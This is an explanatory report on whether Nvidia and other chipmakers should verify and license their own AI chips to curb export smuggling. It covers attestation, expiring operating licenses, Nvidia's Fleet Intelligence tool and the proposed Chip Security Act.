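# Should chipmakers verify and license their own AI chips?

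## What checking and licensing an AI chip involves

AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most of those in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of these are designed by Nvidia, an American company. The US government restricts where exporters may send the most powerful chips, but smugglers have found ways around the restrictions. Policy researchers have proposed two technical remedies. One is for a chip to produce signed evidence about itself for someone to check remotely. The other is for a chip to require a license that expires, so its owner has to keep renewing it. Both remedies require someone to hold secret keys and make decisions about other people's hardware. The chip's maker is the obvious candidate, but even supporters of the remedies disagree about whether it should have that role.

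The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers American export controls, which require sellers to get a government license to export certain chips or to sell to certain buyers and destinations. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a license for advanced chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries, meaning the movement of exported chips to places or users that their export authorization does not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control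 battleground*: a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears.

### Five hundred silent GPUs

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 8,000 export-controlled GPUs for its data center under a valid license. For months, all 8,000 respond to a remote server's identity checks. Then 500 stop responding. A case of this size is realistic, since Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

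Who notices the missing replies depends on who runs the server. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies specializing in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If the Malaysian buyer is one of those companies, the missing replies should show up there. If not, perhaps only its own engineers will know. The Malaysian government is preparing a law that would make data centers disclose, among other things, how many GPUs they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, but that count would not change if chips later left the building.

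The missing replies also have many possible causes. A network switch may have failed, the operator may have unplugged some racks for repair, a new firewall rule may be blocking the server, or the chips may be on a ship. Until the cause is known, somebody has to decide whether to assume a violation, and either choice can cause harm. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss the related problem of chips that reply suspiciously slowly. They suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. They also list false alarms, and the resulting disruption to legitimate users, as an open research question.

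Governments and Nvidia can take several measures against the company, none of which stops the 500 GPUs from computing. BIS can refuse it future export licenses or put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. Malaysian authorities can investigate under the country's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Nvidia can decline to sell the company more chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply with its new requirements.

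### Signatures and attestation

Everything a distant party can learn from the chip itself depends on digital signatures. A signature scheme uses two related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, a string of digits that matches only that message. Anyone with the public key can check the match, but cannot work out the private key or sign a different message. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the message is true.

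Each AI chip that can be checked this way contains its own private key, called the device key. To rely on a signature made with that key, the checking party must know that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a laptop imitating one. The chipmaker confirms this with a certificate, a statement signed with the maker's own key that the public key belongs to that chip.

Attestation combines these pieces. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, describes the general scheme in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. A device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" decides what to do based on the verdict. The verifier and the relying party can be different organizations. In the Malaysian case, Nvidia could be the verifier and BIS the relying party.

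A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the checking process for one generation of GPUs. It begins with a fresh random number, which serves as a challenge. The chip returns a signed report with measurements of its low-level software, which are short fingerprints computed from the code that change if the code changes. The verifier then checks the chip's certificate, including whether it has been revoked, and uses the certificate to check the report's signature. Last, it compares the measurements with their expected values, called reference values. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the output includes a single overall result, true or false.

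The random number prevents the data center from recording one good reply from each chip, selling the chip, and playing the recording back at every later check. Without the reference values, a verifier could confirm which chip replied but could not judge its software. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, an IETF draft (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers of these values.

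Passing the check establishes the chip's identity and its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, but not its location. The verifier can test the location by timing the chip's reply, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Shenzhen is some 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 17 milliseconds. A reply that arrives in five cannot have come from Shenzhen. This only works if the chip's owner cannot extract the device key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who could read the key might load it onto a second chip, which would then reply from the approved address. In the Malaysian case, the owner could then move 500 GPUs without anyone noticing.

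Attestation also does not show who is using the chip. The November 2026 rule covers data centers that rent computing power above a certain threshold to companies based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives that threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips by rated speed. A data center could exceed it even if every GPU is in its rack and passes every check.

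### Licenses that run out

An operating license goes further than attestation, because the chip's behavior depends on it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed public design. In this design, a license is a small file that lists the chip it is for, a serial number, and an amount of computation. The issuer, which Petrie assumes is a regulator, signs the file with its private key. An operating license is separate from the export license that a government grants for a sale, although the same agency might issue both.

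When the chip starts up, its firmware looks for a license. It verifies the signature, checks that the license is for this chip, and checks that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted, so that nobody can use a license twice. If the license passes, the firmware records the number and adds the allowance to an internal meter, which counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops computing until it finds another valid license. O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder variant in which an unlicensed chip keeps running at reduced capacity.

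Petrie's sample license lets a chip run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-center GPU, that lasts just under seven days. Shorter licenses stop a missing chip sooner, but the chip then has more used licenses to record, in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses for this, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burns one fuse and a chip has 50 left, each license would have to last more than a month to cover five years of continuous use. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to send a fresh request to the regulator each time it starts, which saves the fuses but makes the system more complicated.

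In the Malaysian example, when the issuer learns that 500 GPUs are out of contact, it stops issuing licenses for those device numbers. The chips, wherever they are, use up their remaining allowance and stop. This takes longer if the company has saved up unused licenses, so Petrie would have the regulator demand attestations that a chip has used its old licenses before it gets new ones. Unless the hardware is changed, someone with physical access to a chip could still physically attack it, though Petrie expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

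A shut-off command has to reach the chip, so it works at once on a GPU that is online but not at all on one kept off the internet, where a competent smuggler would keep it. If the issuer instead declines to renew a license, the chip stops when the license expires, with no connection needed. Petrie notes that owners of isolated chips could apply for licenses by email. The drawback of licensing is that a long outage at the issuer, or a loss of funding, also stops the 7,500 GPUs that stayed in place. Chips keep running if a shut-off system breaks down.

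An operating license may eventually have much the same effect on a chip's owner as a kill switch, since both let someone else stop the hardware. Some proponents count this as a benefit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "controllable pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt AI development on chips already in use. If a kill switch is any means by which someone other than the owner can disable a chip remotely, an operating license seems to be a kill switch with a delay.

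### Five powers

The common phrase "holding the keys" to a chip covers, without distinguishing them, five powers a company or agency might have. These powers differ in what the holder could do about the 500 GPUs.

| Power | What its holder can do | Use against the 500 GPUs | On Nvidia's data-center GPUs today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying device keys | Vouch that a public key belongs to a genuine chip | None after the sale, but no check works without it | Exists |
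| Signing firmware | Decide which low-level software a chip will accept | Could add a license requirement, if the chips receive the update | Exists |
| Checking evidence | Pass or fail a chip's attestation | Shows that the replies are missing | Exists |
| Issuing operating licenses | Grant or withhold further computation | Stops the chips when their allowance ends | Proposed |
| Revoking keys | Declare a key or certificate invalid | Makes later attestations fail | Exists |

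Most of the evidence for the last column comes from Nvidia. The company runs a public service for the certificates used in attestation, and its *Architecture Overview* lists a central attestation service and software for checking a GPU locally. Petrie quotes the H100 product brief, which describes a component that authenticates the firmware before the GPU may boot. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of a device's identity certificate.

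When a chip's certificate is revoked, the status service reports that it is no longer valid, and the verifier then fails the chip. The chip itself keeps working, so revocation has no effect on a GPU in a Shenzhen warehouse where nobody asks for attestations. Revoking a firmware signing key could have a stronger effect, because the H100's boot check includes key revocation and a chip might then fail to start with software signed by the old key.

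Operating licenses have a commercial precedent outside AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. Representative Bill Foster said in 2025 that he wanted chips not to boot without an export license, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Chip Security Act is about verifying whether chips have been diverted. By early December 2026, the last negotiator had approved including it in the annual defense bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

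Different organizations can hold the five powers, but the powers are not independent. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, which a chip uses to recognize a real license. The maker's signature on the firmware protects that key. Whoever holds the firmware signing key could therefore ship a version that accepts licenses from a different issuer or requires no license. A government that issued every license itself would still have to trust the maker not to ship such a version, at least until chips came with the issuer's public key in memory that no update can change.

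Supporters of giving the chipmaker the whole job argue that it already has the other four powers, so adding licenses is a smaller step for it than for anyone else. Nvidia said in a 2025 statement, described by Transformer, that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas for GPUs. Others, including Petrie, want a public body to make the decisions. He would let the chipmaker distribute licenses from its servers but probably not decide who gets one, because a company that fears bad publicity has a reason not to refuse.

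## What Nvidia already checks and which keys it holds

Nvidia built its attestation service mainly for customers who rent GPUs in data centers whose operators they do not fully trust. A hospital, for example, might want to analyze patient records on a rented GPU without letting the data center's staff read them. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that shield data from the owner of the machine processing it, offers that protection. Attestation lets the hospital confirm, before it sends any data, that it is dealing with a genuine Nvidia chip running Nvidia's firmware. The hospital requests this check for its own benefit. If the same check were used for export enforcement, a data center that had sold some of its chips to a smuggler would want to avoid it.

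### One check from start to finish

One server in the Malaysian data center has eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia certified each chip's device key long before the server reached Malaysia. The certificates lead back to Nvidia's own top-level key, its "root of trust", so anyone who trusts that key can recognize all of the chips.

The operator has installed a small Nvidia program, called an agent, on the server. According to *Usage*, a page of Nvidia's manual for the agent, when the operator enrolls the server with Nvidia's service, the agent stores the addresses where it sends data and gets the random numbers for its checks. By default, it starts an attestation every 24 hours. Nvidia's list of settings shows that the operator can change the interval or turn attestation off.

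The agent collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which runs in Nvidia's cloud. The agent cannot alter the measurements without invalidating the signature. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* lists what the service returns: results for the random number, the signature and the certificate, the reason for any revocation, the measurements that differ from the expected ones, and an overall result.

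The expected values come from Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), signed files that Nvidia generates when it builds each version of the vBIOS, the firmware that starts up the GPU. Because Nvidia produces both the firmware and the expected values, a pass shows only that the firmware is what Nvidia released, not that it is free of flaws or of functions the chip's owner would object to. If Nvidia added a license requirement to the firmware, chips with the new version would still pass.

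NRAS signs its verdict, so other organizations can rely on it without repeating the check. For example, when a customer asks Intel's attestation service to check an Nvidia GPU, the service forwards the evidence to NRAS and copies Nvidia's verdict into a statement that Intel signs. Both companies also support a verifier that runs locally, although Nvidia's version ordinarily gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia's servers.

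| Step | Who controls it | What could happen if the controller were careless or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the device key | Nvidia | An imitation could pass as a real chip |
| Starting the check | The operator | No evidence would arrive |
| Supplying the random number | Nvidia | An old reply could pass as a new one |
| Measuring and signing | The chip, running Nvidia's firmware | The signed measurements could be false |
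| Writing the reference values | Nvidia | Altered firmware could pass, or good firmware fail |
| Reporting revoked certificates | Nvidia | A chip with a stolen key could go on passing |
| Giving the verdict | Nvidia | Any chip could pass or fail |

The operator controls only one of these steps, but the later ones can't happen unless the operator cooperates. This isn't much of a problem for the hospital, because it can refuse to send its data until a check succeeds. An export agency has nothing similar to withhold once somebody else owns the chip.

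To run the system, Nvidia needs several secret keys besides the one that signs firmware. It signs device certificates, reference values and NRAS verdicts, and can use a different key for each. Anyone with the verdict key could issue a pass for a chip that does not exist. The key for reference values would be less useful alone, because a chip would run altered firmware only if it had Nvidia's firmware signature. None of these keys can be used to send orders to a chip that is already running.

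Nvidia had published few detailed specifications of its GPU confidential computing system, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University had to piece together how it works from scattered disclosures in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). This matters for export enforcement because a regulator would be relying on a mechanism that few people outside the company can fully describe.

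### From an option to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence, the tool that now applies these checks to whole data centers, began as a maintenance product. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help operators find overheating chips, failing parts and wasted power. The company made it generally available in May 2026 for free. Most of its functions are still unrelated to export controls. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that the changes in version 1.9 were mostly to error messages and dashboard layout.

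The announcement of November 30, 2026 made the option a requirement for neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) headquartered outside the United States. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and had created new compliance posts. The requirement would seem not to cover a Malaysian bank that bought GPUs for its own use, even though a smuggler could set up a bank's subsidiary about as easily as a cloud company.

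Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs at the time of the announcement, about as many as in 12 data centers the size of the Malaysian one. That is fewer than Nvidia operates itself, since it describes its DGX Cloud service as having hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

The figure is a very small share of the world's data-center GPUs. TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million in 2023. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that it had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he appears to have counted the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs. Halving his number and adding the 2023 estimate gives nearly 7 million, of which 100,000 is about 1.5 percent. The true share must be lower, because this total leaves out the older Hopper chips shipped in 2024 and everything shipped since October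 2025.

However, that percentage is a poor guide to how the requirement will work. Operators had installed the tool voluntarily until then, and the figure includes GPUs in the United States, which don't need to be tracked to find out whether GPUs have left countries like Malaysia. The share of GPUs covered at non-American neoclouds would be a better measure, but Nvidia's announcement gave only the worldwide total.

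The 100,000 may also include chips that the tool cannot attest. Fleet Intelligence monitors several generations of GPUs, including the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips since version 1.4, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. That excludes Hopper, the generation of the H100, which was the standard chip for training large AI models in 2023 and 2024.

This seems odd, because Hopper was the generation that introduced Nvidia's confidential computing, and an H100 can produce attestations. The chip's operating mode may explain it. Nvidia's software collects evidence one way from GPUs in confidential-computing mode and another way from GPUs outside it, and most data centers run their chips outside it. If Hopper doesn't support the second way, Fleet Intelligence could attest an H100 only at sites that had turned on confidential computing.

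If the Malaysian company's 8,000 GPUs were H100s, Fleet Intelligence could still list their serial numbers, temperatures and firmware versions. But the data would come from software on the company's own servers, without a signature from the chips. The list would be a useful inventory for an honest operator, but an auditor who suspected the operator would have little evidence beyond the operator's own claims.

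### Where the location comes from

Press accounts disagree about how Fleet Intelligence locates a chip. PC Guide, citing Reuters, wrote that the software estimates location from the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as from an internet address. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* attributed the feature to network data and "system configuration". Wccftech reported Nvidia's statement that the technology indicates the country where a chip is operating.

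Nvidia's documentation clearly describes only one source of a server's location, the operator. Each server can belong to a "compute zone", which should represent a region or data center, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*. Every zone has a location, and an administrator can set its city, country, latitude and longitude, as Nvidia's *Update compute zone* explains. In early versions, users assigned servers to zones by hand on the dashboard. Since version 1.4.2 the agent has supplied the zone, but it takes the zone's name from the operator's own settings rather than measuring where the server is. If the operator leaves the setting blank, the server appears as "Unassigned".

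Nvidia's list of the data held on each server also includes a city, country and coordinates for the server itself, next to its public internet address. The list does not explain how the service fills in this second location. Nvidia could look up the internet address in a commercial database that matches addresses to places, or copy the location of the zone.

The Nvidia release notes mention delay measurements only for monitoring how quickly data reaches the service. The agent's repository (Nvidia, 2026) has separate packages for attestation, enrollment and export, but none for finding a location. However, the agent borrows its code for describing a machine from another open-source project, and Nvidia's servers could time messages without the agent's help. The Reuters account may well be right, but the documentation confirms only that the location is based on what the operator enters.

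The chip does not sign its location, whichever method Nvidia uses to determine it. If one of the 500 missing GPUs came back online in Shenzhen with its old settings, it could pass attestation while its record still listed it in Kuala Lumpur. Its internet address might reveal the move, but that address shows where a company's traffic joins the public internet, and large companies often route traffic through another country for ordinary reasons.

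Timing would be stronger evidence of a chip's location if Nvidia timed the chip's signed reply, because timing the agent's ordinary messages would only locate the computer that sent them. A method no more accurate than an internet address might distinguish Malaysia from China, but it would not show whether a chip had moved from an approved building in Kuala Lumpur to an unapproved one across the city.

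### Who receives the records

In normal use the data goes to Nvidia, although Nvidia called it "customer managed" in its original announcement, which could suggest that it stays with the customer. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* describes the service as hosted by Nvidia and tells operators to test their connection to an address on nvidia.com. Customers log in to Nvidia's site to see the data.

The agent can also work without Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, remote export is optional, and an operator can write the data to local files or send it to its own monitoring system. The agent's code is public, so operators can inspect what it collects. But a neocloud that kept the data only in local files would have no NRAS verdict on its dashboard and nothing signed by Nvidia to show an auditor, so complying with the new requirement presumably means sending the data to Nvidia.

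How the records reach the US government is less clear. Stanciuc reported that they feed BIS audits and that customers use the tool to prove where their chips are. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reported that Nvidia does the verifying during BIS inspections. The documented route goes through the customer. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* describes a spreadsheet that customers can download, signed by Nvidia if they ask. The spreadsheet lists each server's location and internet address, the serial numbers of its GPUs, the result of its latest integrity check, and the dates it joined and left the service.

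The signature prevents the customer from editing the spreadsheet before handing it over, but a location that an administrator typed in months earlier could still be false. An auditor who sees "Kuala Lumpur" in a file signed by Nvidia could easily assume that Nvidia confirmed the location, when the signature may show only that Nvidia's service stored it. This seems the most serious weakness in using the tool for export audits. Nvidia could reduce it with little effort by marking which locations were measured and which the operator entered.

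### What happens when chips disappear

Fleet Intelligence is better suited to detecting missing chips. If the 500 GPUs are in servers of eight, 63 servers stop reporting. The service marks them as offline and records when they last reported. Even if the company deletes the servers from the dashboard, or the service is set to remove offline servers automatically, they stay in the inventory report with a removal date.

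The service may delete its records before a smuggling investigation starts. Customers can choose how long it keeps their data, and the default in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* was 365 days. More importantly, the service can detect that a server is missing only if the operator once enrolled it. A company that planned to divert 500 GPUs from the start could enroll the other 7,500, and its records would show nothing missing. To catch this, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the number of enrolled chips with the number delivered, which is one reason the site inspections matter.

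The tool also cannot stop a GPU. Nvidia designed the agent to be read-only, so it collects data but does not change how the chips or servers work. The operator can stop the agent or withdraw a server from the service with one command, and a buyer of smuggled GPUs in Shenzhen has no reason to install it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not switch off smuggled GPUs even if it found them in China through the service, though the data might help it work out how they got there.

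The requirement for neoclouds therefore depends on Nvidia's commercial power over its customers. A neocloud that removes the agent keeps its working GPUs but risks losing its supply of new ones. That risk gives a company that wants to buy the next generation of chips a strong reason to keep the agent installed, but it does little to deter a shell company that intends to disappear.

### Two earlier locks

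Nvidia has twice gone beyond monitoring and limited what its products would do for people who already had them. Neither case involved export controls, but both give some idea of how well such limits work.

The first is its virtual-GPU software, which lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one physical server) share a GPU. Customers pay for licenses, which Nvidia has sold in this form for about a decade. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a server, by default for a day, and renews it while it runs. Without a license, a virtual machine works normally for about 20 minutes, then slows down, and after 24 hours is nearly unusable until it gets one. Customers can use a license server in Nvidia's cloud or run one on their own premises, which also works without an internet connection.

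Nvidia's license for dividing a GPU among virtual machines is the closest thing it has to an operating license. The license expires, performance degrades gradually without it, and the system works at isolated sites, so Nvidia already knows how to run such a system for paying customers. But the license controls only a software feature. Customers who don't need virtual machines can still run the same GPU at full speed without it, so a missing license has never made a chip unusable.

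Outsiders have defeated the lock. In 2021, hobbyists published a way to use the feature on consumer cards where Nvidia had not enabled it, and others have found ways to avoid the licensing. Nvidia kept selling licenses. Large companies have reasons to pay that do not depend on the lock's strength, such as technical support and the risk of a lawsuit. Those reasons would matter little to a smuggler who has already broken export law.

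The second case, a limit on cryptocurrency mining, went worse. In early 2021, miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. That February, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Ethereum was then the most popular currency to mine on GPUs. A spokesman said that the driver (the software through which a computer operates the card), the chip and the firmware authenticated one another to keep users from removing the limit. In March, Nvidia itself released a test driver that did not apply the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but people had already made copies.

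Nvidia extended the limit to new versions of several other cards that May. By August, one mining program could run limited cards at about 70 percent of their unrestricted mining speed, and by May 2022 developers were advertising full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the reason for the limit.

The limit had held, in part, for about 15 months. That was too short to change the gaming card market permanently, but a similar delay might be useful in export control, since AI chips lose much of their advantage when a new generation arrives. However, the RTX 3060 had a list price of $329, while a single data-center GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars, so people would have more reason, and more money, to attack a lock on a data-center GPU.

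Petrie's design for operating licenses avoids some of the weaknesses of both locks. It puts the license check in the chip's firmware, while the virtual-GPU lock relies largely on driver software. It also counts clock cycles, so it does not have to recognize a forbidden kind of calculation, as the mining limit did. But it would not protect against a mistake like the one in March 2021, because Nvidia could just as easily sign and release firmware without the license check by accident.

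## The case for letting chipmakers check and license their own chips

Most people who want chipmakers to police their own exports want them to gather evidence, not to decide which chips may run. Companies would keep track of exported chips and tell the government when something looked wrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any remote check of a chip relies on keys and firmware that its maker controls.
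2. The maker can add new checks to chips it has already sold.
3. The maker knows more than a regulator about who has its chips.
4. The maker can start sooner than a regulator could.
5. The government can punish a maker that exports carelessly.
6. So chipmakers should do the checking.

The conclusion could be wrong even if the first five claims are true, because a company well placed to find smuggling may prefer not to find it among its own customers. Some of the claims are also much stronger than others.

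The claim about keys is hard to dispute, because BIS would need Nvidia's certificates to tell a real GPU from an imitation even if it built its own verifier. The keys also help with a problem that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Chip designers often don't sell to the final user, so a GPU may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, which makes it harder for American law enforcement to notice a diversion or intervene. Nvidia can recognize a GPU that responds to a check, however many times it has changed hands.

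The same supply chain weakens the claim that Nvidia knows who has its chips. Nvidia may know only the server manufacturer, not the shell company in Malaysia that buys the chips two sales later. Senator Tom Cotton's office, arguing for the Chip Security Act he introduced, cited a Wall Street Journal report that employees of Super Micro Computer, a server manufacturer, had been arrested over alleged sales to China. Nvidia is trying to learn more about its buyers. According to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*, it is setting up a team to review customers, products and services for national security risks, and looking for a chief compliance officer who would report to both the chief executive and the board. Nvidia announced these plans a day before Huang was due to face questions from three House committees, and it is too early to know how much difference they will make.

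Nvidia can probably add checks to chips it has already sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from IAPS, the institute where Grunewald works, concluded that timing-based location verification could run entirely in software. A smuggler could refuse to install the update, but the chip would then not respond to the new check, which would at least give investigators a lead.

Liability may be the best reason to involve a large American company. The Malaysian shell company can disappear before anyone fines it, while Nvidia has its headquarters and executives within reach of American courts and needs BIS's permission for many of its sales. The export regulations also make it harder to plead ignorance. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.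 If Nvidia's own records showed that 500 GPUs stopped reporting one week and the same customer placed a new order the next, Nvidia would struggle to claim it suspected nothing. But this works only if Nvidia has the records, and the threat of liability gives it a reason not to collect them unless the law requires it to.

Supporters also argue that this approach protects privacy. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, points out that under the Chip Security Act companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so the government would not get a live feed. A foreign data center might well accept this more readily than reporting to an American agency, if it believed the agency could not simply demand the data from Nvidia.

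### What the checks would cost

In September 2026, Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most detailed comparison of methods. They considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inference from nearby networks, and timing. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria at the time.

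The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of those two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. This suggests that the gap is large compared with the uncertainty about costs, although a mistake in the underlying model could affect every scenario. The researchers still think timing has serious limitations, and they recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

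This ranking helps the case for chipmakers, because secure timing needs a signed reply from the chip, while an inspector with a list of serial numbers needs much less from Nvidia.

It also complicates the claim that Nvidia can start soonest. Fleet Intelligence is already running, but from Nvidia's documentation it looks more like inventory software than a secure timing system. The CSET researchers found that inventory software was not secure enough, so Nvidia's head start is in a method they would not yet accept.

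A timing system might not take much longer. It would need "landmark" servers in data centers around the world to send signals to the chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If the Malaysian company paid $25,000 for each of its 8,000 GPUs, that would be less than half a percent of its bill. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several verification methods, each chosen partly because it could be ready in about a year.

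A year's delay could matter a great deal. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is nearly 19,000 a month, enough to fill more than two data centers the size of the Malaysian one. The true number could be much higher or lower, because investigators and journalists have documented only a little over ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to guess how many others there were.

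### Does BIS have the staff?

FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, wrote that BIS "cannot keep up with diversion on this scale", citing a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. CAIS Action Fund also argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling, but does not quantify the shortage.

BIS probably couldn't hire enough staff to check millions of chips by hand. That is a reason to automate the checks, but it doesn't settle who should run them. If IAPS is right that a timing system costs less than $1 million, BIS could presumably afford one, which weakens supporters' claim that only a company can pay for the checks.

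The staffing argument is more convincing for the work that follows a failed check. If one in a thousand of the seven million GPUs in the world's data centers stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, there would be 7,000 false alarms a month. Somebody would have to call the operators, ask about broken switches and canceled contracts, and decide which cases to investigate. IAPS's estimate for setting up and maintaining the system presumably leaves out most of this work. Nvidia's support engineers already deal with many of these operators, so they could rule out ordinary failures faster than a BIS officer who had never seen the site.

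BIS would still have to investigate the remaining cases, using the company's reports alongside its existing evidence, which Tavenner says includes licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and checks on overseas buyers. If companies had to do the first round, BIS would need fewer new staff, but probably still some. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* is more optimistic, arguing that the United States could allow more exports in return for security measures on the chips "without additional government spending".

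### The Chip Security Act

Congress seems likely to turn part of this argument into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and the Senate put a companion version into its annual defense bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Eastland that by December 4 the Act was on its way into the final defense bill with minimal changes. Congress had not released the final text and both chambers still had to vote, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

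Under the March version of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department must, within a year of enactment, require exported chips to have a mechanism "that enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The wording covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so GPUs already in a Malaysian data center would seem to fall outside it until someone moved or sold them.

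The duty falls first on Commerce, which would then impose it on whoever exports the chips, and that may be a server manufacturer rather than Nvidia. The chipmaker's role would depend on which method the exporter used, and Congress has widened that choice over time. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The March 2026 version accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Eastland also described the bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. A server manufacturer could perhaps comply by sending auditors to its customers, without Nvidia's help. It might also collect sworn statements from them, but statements alone should not count as "reliable verification", since a shell company would readily sign one.

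Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose among these methods. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the text as leaving the choice to Commerce, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes it as the companies' choice. The quoted provision seems to allow either. The CSET researchers recommend that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets their four criteria. Under those criteria, BIS would accept site inspections and reject inventory software, even though the Act might allow both.

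Rehman's main objection is that "periodic" inspections need not be random. If the Malaysian company knew that auditors were coming in June, it could borrow 500 GPUs for the week. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice inspections in its regulations.

The reporting duty leaves a good deal to the company's judgment. The version that Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If 500 GPUs went silent, that probably wouldn't be credible evidence after a weekend but probably would be after three months without an explanation. In between, the answer is unclear, and an exporter that wanted to keep its customer could wait a long time without clearly breaking the law. A fixed deadline, such as reporting any chip silent for 30 days, would remove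 most of this discretion but cause more false alarms.

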